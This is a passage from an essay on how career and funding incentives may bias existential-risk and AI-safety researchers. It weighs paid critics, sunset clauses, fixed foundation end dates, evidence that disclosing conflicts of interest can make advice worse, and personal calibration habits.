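A funder could also pay people to defend positions that nobody gains from defending, as the LessWrong writer suggested. The writer thought most of effective altruism's causes needed such people, because exposing a bad argument benefits everyone who might have believed it, but each of them only a little.

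A foundation could set aside a small share of each large grant to pay someone to make the best case against it. The critic would argue against the grant whatever she thought, so her opposition would not be evidence against it, but her arguments could still be good. They would help most in a field where few outsiders have both the knowledge and the time to object.

The scheme would also create a new career that depends on holding a particular conclusion. After ten years as a professional sceptic, a critic might find it as hard to become more worried as Guzey thinks safety researchers find it to become less worried. Hiring critics for short periods from other lines of work would reduce that problem. The foundation would have to resist choosing weak critics. Even good criticism may not change anyone's mind, as the worried forecasters and sceptics found after arguing with each other for eight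 weeks.

A simpler arrangement is to have people criticize their own case instead of relying on a critic. When Babcock's team asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between plaintiffs and defendants nearly closed. Funders could ask grant applicants for the same list.

### Dates on which things end

Under a sunset clause, a government agency closes on a set date, usually four to twelve years away, unless legislators vote to keep it. Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and most other American states soon followed. In most legislatures it is easier to block a bill than to pass one, which normally protects an existing agency. A sunset clause removes that protection, because the agency closes if the bill to renew it is blocked.

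Sunset reviews do close some agencies. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely, 1994) cites a count in which states closed about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, though in Texas and most other states these were mainly minor. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) looked at 505 more recent reviews in 11 states and found that 104 boards or laws, or 21%, had ended. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small committees. In the other ten states the figure was about 11%.

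The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged. The Texas Lottery Commission was in the second group, since legislators let it expire in 2025 but gave the lottery to another department. About 7% of reviews ended in outright closure.

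The effect of sunset laws also seems to wear off. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first few rounds of review eliminate the weakest agencies, and the rest then learn how to survive. According to Baugus and Bose, a Texas senator who had served twice on the state's sunset commission introduced a bill to abolish it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness. The commission still exists, and says it saves Texas $17 for every $1 it costs. Baugus and Bose also cite a comparison that found no clear difference in spending between states with sunset laws and states without them.

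For an existential-risk institute, a review every few years could make matters worse. Guzey's Department of X would have an incentive to describe X as especially pressing in the year before each review. A closing date that nobody can extend removes that incentive, and some philanthropists have set one for their foundations. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, ordered his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion of Chuck Feeney's duty-free fortune and closed in 2020. Employees of such a foundation can't save their jobs by finding that the problem is still urgent, although their search for new jobs may influence their work in the last year.

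A fixed date can also end good work too soon, because someone has to choose it before the evidence comes in. If MIRI's founders had given it ten years, it would have closed in 2010, before anyone had built the kind of AI system that people now argue about.

### When admitting an interest makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing conflicts of interest made advice worse. Disclosure is the most common remedy for such conflicts. It takes little effort and lets everyone keep their job.

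Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes two experiments. In the first, 147 students played either advisers or guessers. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value, earning more for a closer guess. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Half of the guessers advised by the second group saw a note in large type disclosing this incentive.

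The second experiment had 261 participants and used four real houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew about the tax valuations and recent sales nearby. Those who had to disclose their interest did so by hand below their advice.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a jar (average value $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
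| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advice on a house (average price $190,400) | $204,300 | $236,100 | $255,400 |
| Guess | $202,500 | $221,200 | $229,600 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Guessers did trust the advice less after a warning, but the advisers had exaggerated by more than enough to offset this. With the coins, the average guess after a warning was almost exactly right, but only because people tend to underestimate jars of coins and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up. Individual guesses were less accurate than without a warning, off by $6.69 on average instead of $5.14. This problem didn't arise with the houses, where disclosure cut the guessers' earnings by more than a third.

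Cain thinks advisers exaggerate partly because they expect people to discount their advice, and partly because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The second explanation, called moral licensing, may not fit so well. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) pools 115 experiments and finds good evidence for the effect only when other people are watching, whereas Cain's advisers were anonymous to the people they advised.

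Sah repeated the house experiment in 2019, and advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing their interest. The harm to guessers was less clear, and showed up only in their earnings when she combined her results with the original ones.

Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, for instance by showing the guesser that the advice fell outside the possible range. Biased experts in real life usually believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. The point is fair for AI risk, where no estimate is obviously out of range. But Cain was defending his own results, though the article declares no conflicts of interest.

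Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a man who offered ferry passengers either $5 for answering a survey or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the ticket, 20% took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, they trusted him less, but 42% took it. They didn't want to insult him or cost him the bonus. People who read a report on AI at home feel less pressure, but a junior colleague or an official in a meeting may feel just as much.

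Admitting a bias can make an expert seem more qualified. Sah and her colleagues studied men whose surgeons had just told them that they had prostate cancer. Of those whose surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised version with an actor playing the surgeon, the gap was much smaller, 74% to 65%, and the men who heard the admission trusted the surgeon's expertise more. A researcher who says "I work on AI risk, so I'm bound to be worried" may also seem more expert for saying so.

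Disclosure works better on people who can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to be paid for accurate guesses or for high guesses by the people they advised. When nobody would find out, 63% chose the payment for high guesses, but only 33% did when they had to reveal their choice. With disclosure, the share of guessers who got the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. METR makes a similar choice by refusing money from AI companies, which lets it announce that it has none to declare. But a researcher can't as easily give up her friends or the ten years she has spent on a theory.

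### What one person can do

The simplest thing someone who works on existential risk can do without waiting for a funder is to stay employable elsewhere. Donald Henderson, for example, moved from smallpox to running a school of public health. For many AI safety researchers, though, the obvious alternative is a job building more capable AI. A researcher with no other alternative has a reason to keep on good terms with the companies, and she may come to understate the risk rather than overstate it. Skills that a university, a government or an ordinary software firm would pay for are safer.

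She can also write down in advance what would change her mind, as the asteroid network did when it decided which probabilities would trigger a new notice or an all-clear. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks an important safety test has a 60% chance of going well. If a good result would lower her estimate to 12%, a bad one must raise it to 32%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. If a bad result would raise her estimate but a good one would leave it at 20%, her estimates are inconsistent, and she can correct them before she knows the result and has a reason to explain it away.

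Dated forecasts can show whether a researcher leans toward alarm or reassurance. Over several years she might record a hundred predictions about AI that she thinks are 70% likely, half of them alarming and half reassuring. If 35 of each kind come true, she has been fair. If only 20 of the alarming ones do, she has been too easily alarmed. The record can't test her estimate of the chance of extinction, but it would show whether that estimate rose after she took the job, and such evidence is missing for almost everyone in this field.

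Writing down reasons for doubt doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Guzey published his essay on existential-risk careers four months after his list of reasons to dismiss his own views.
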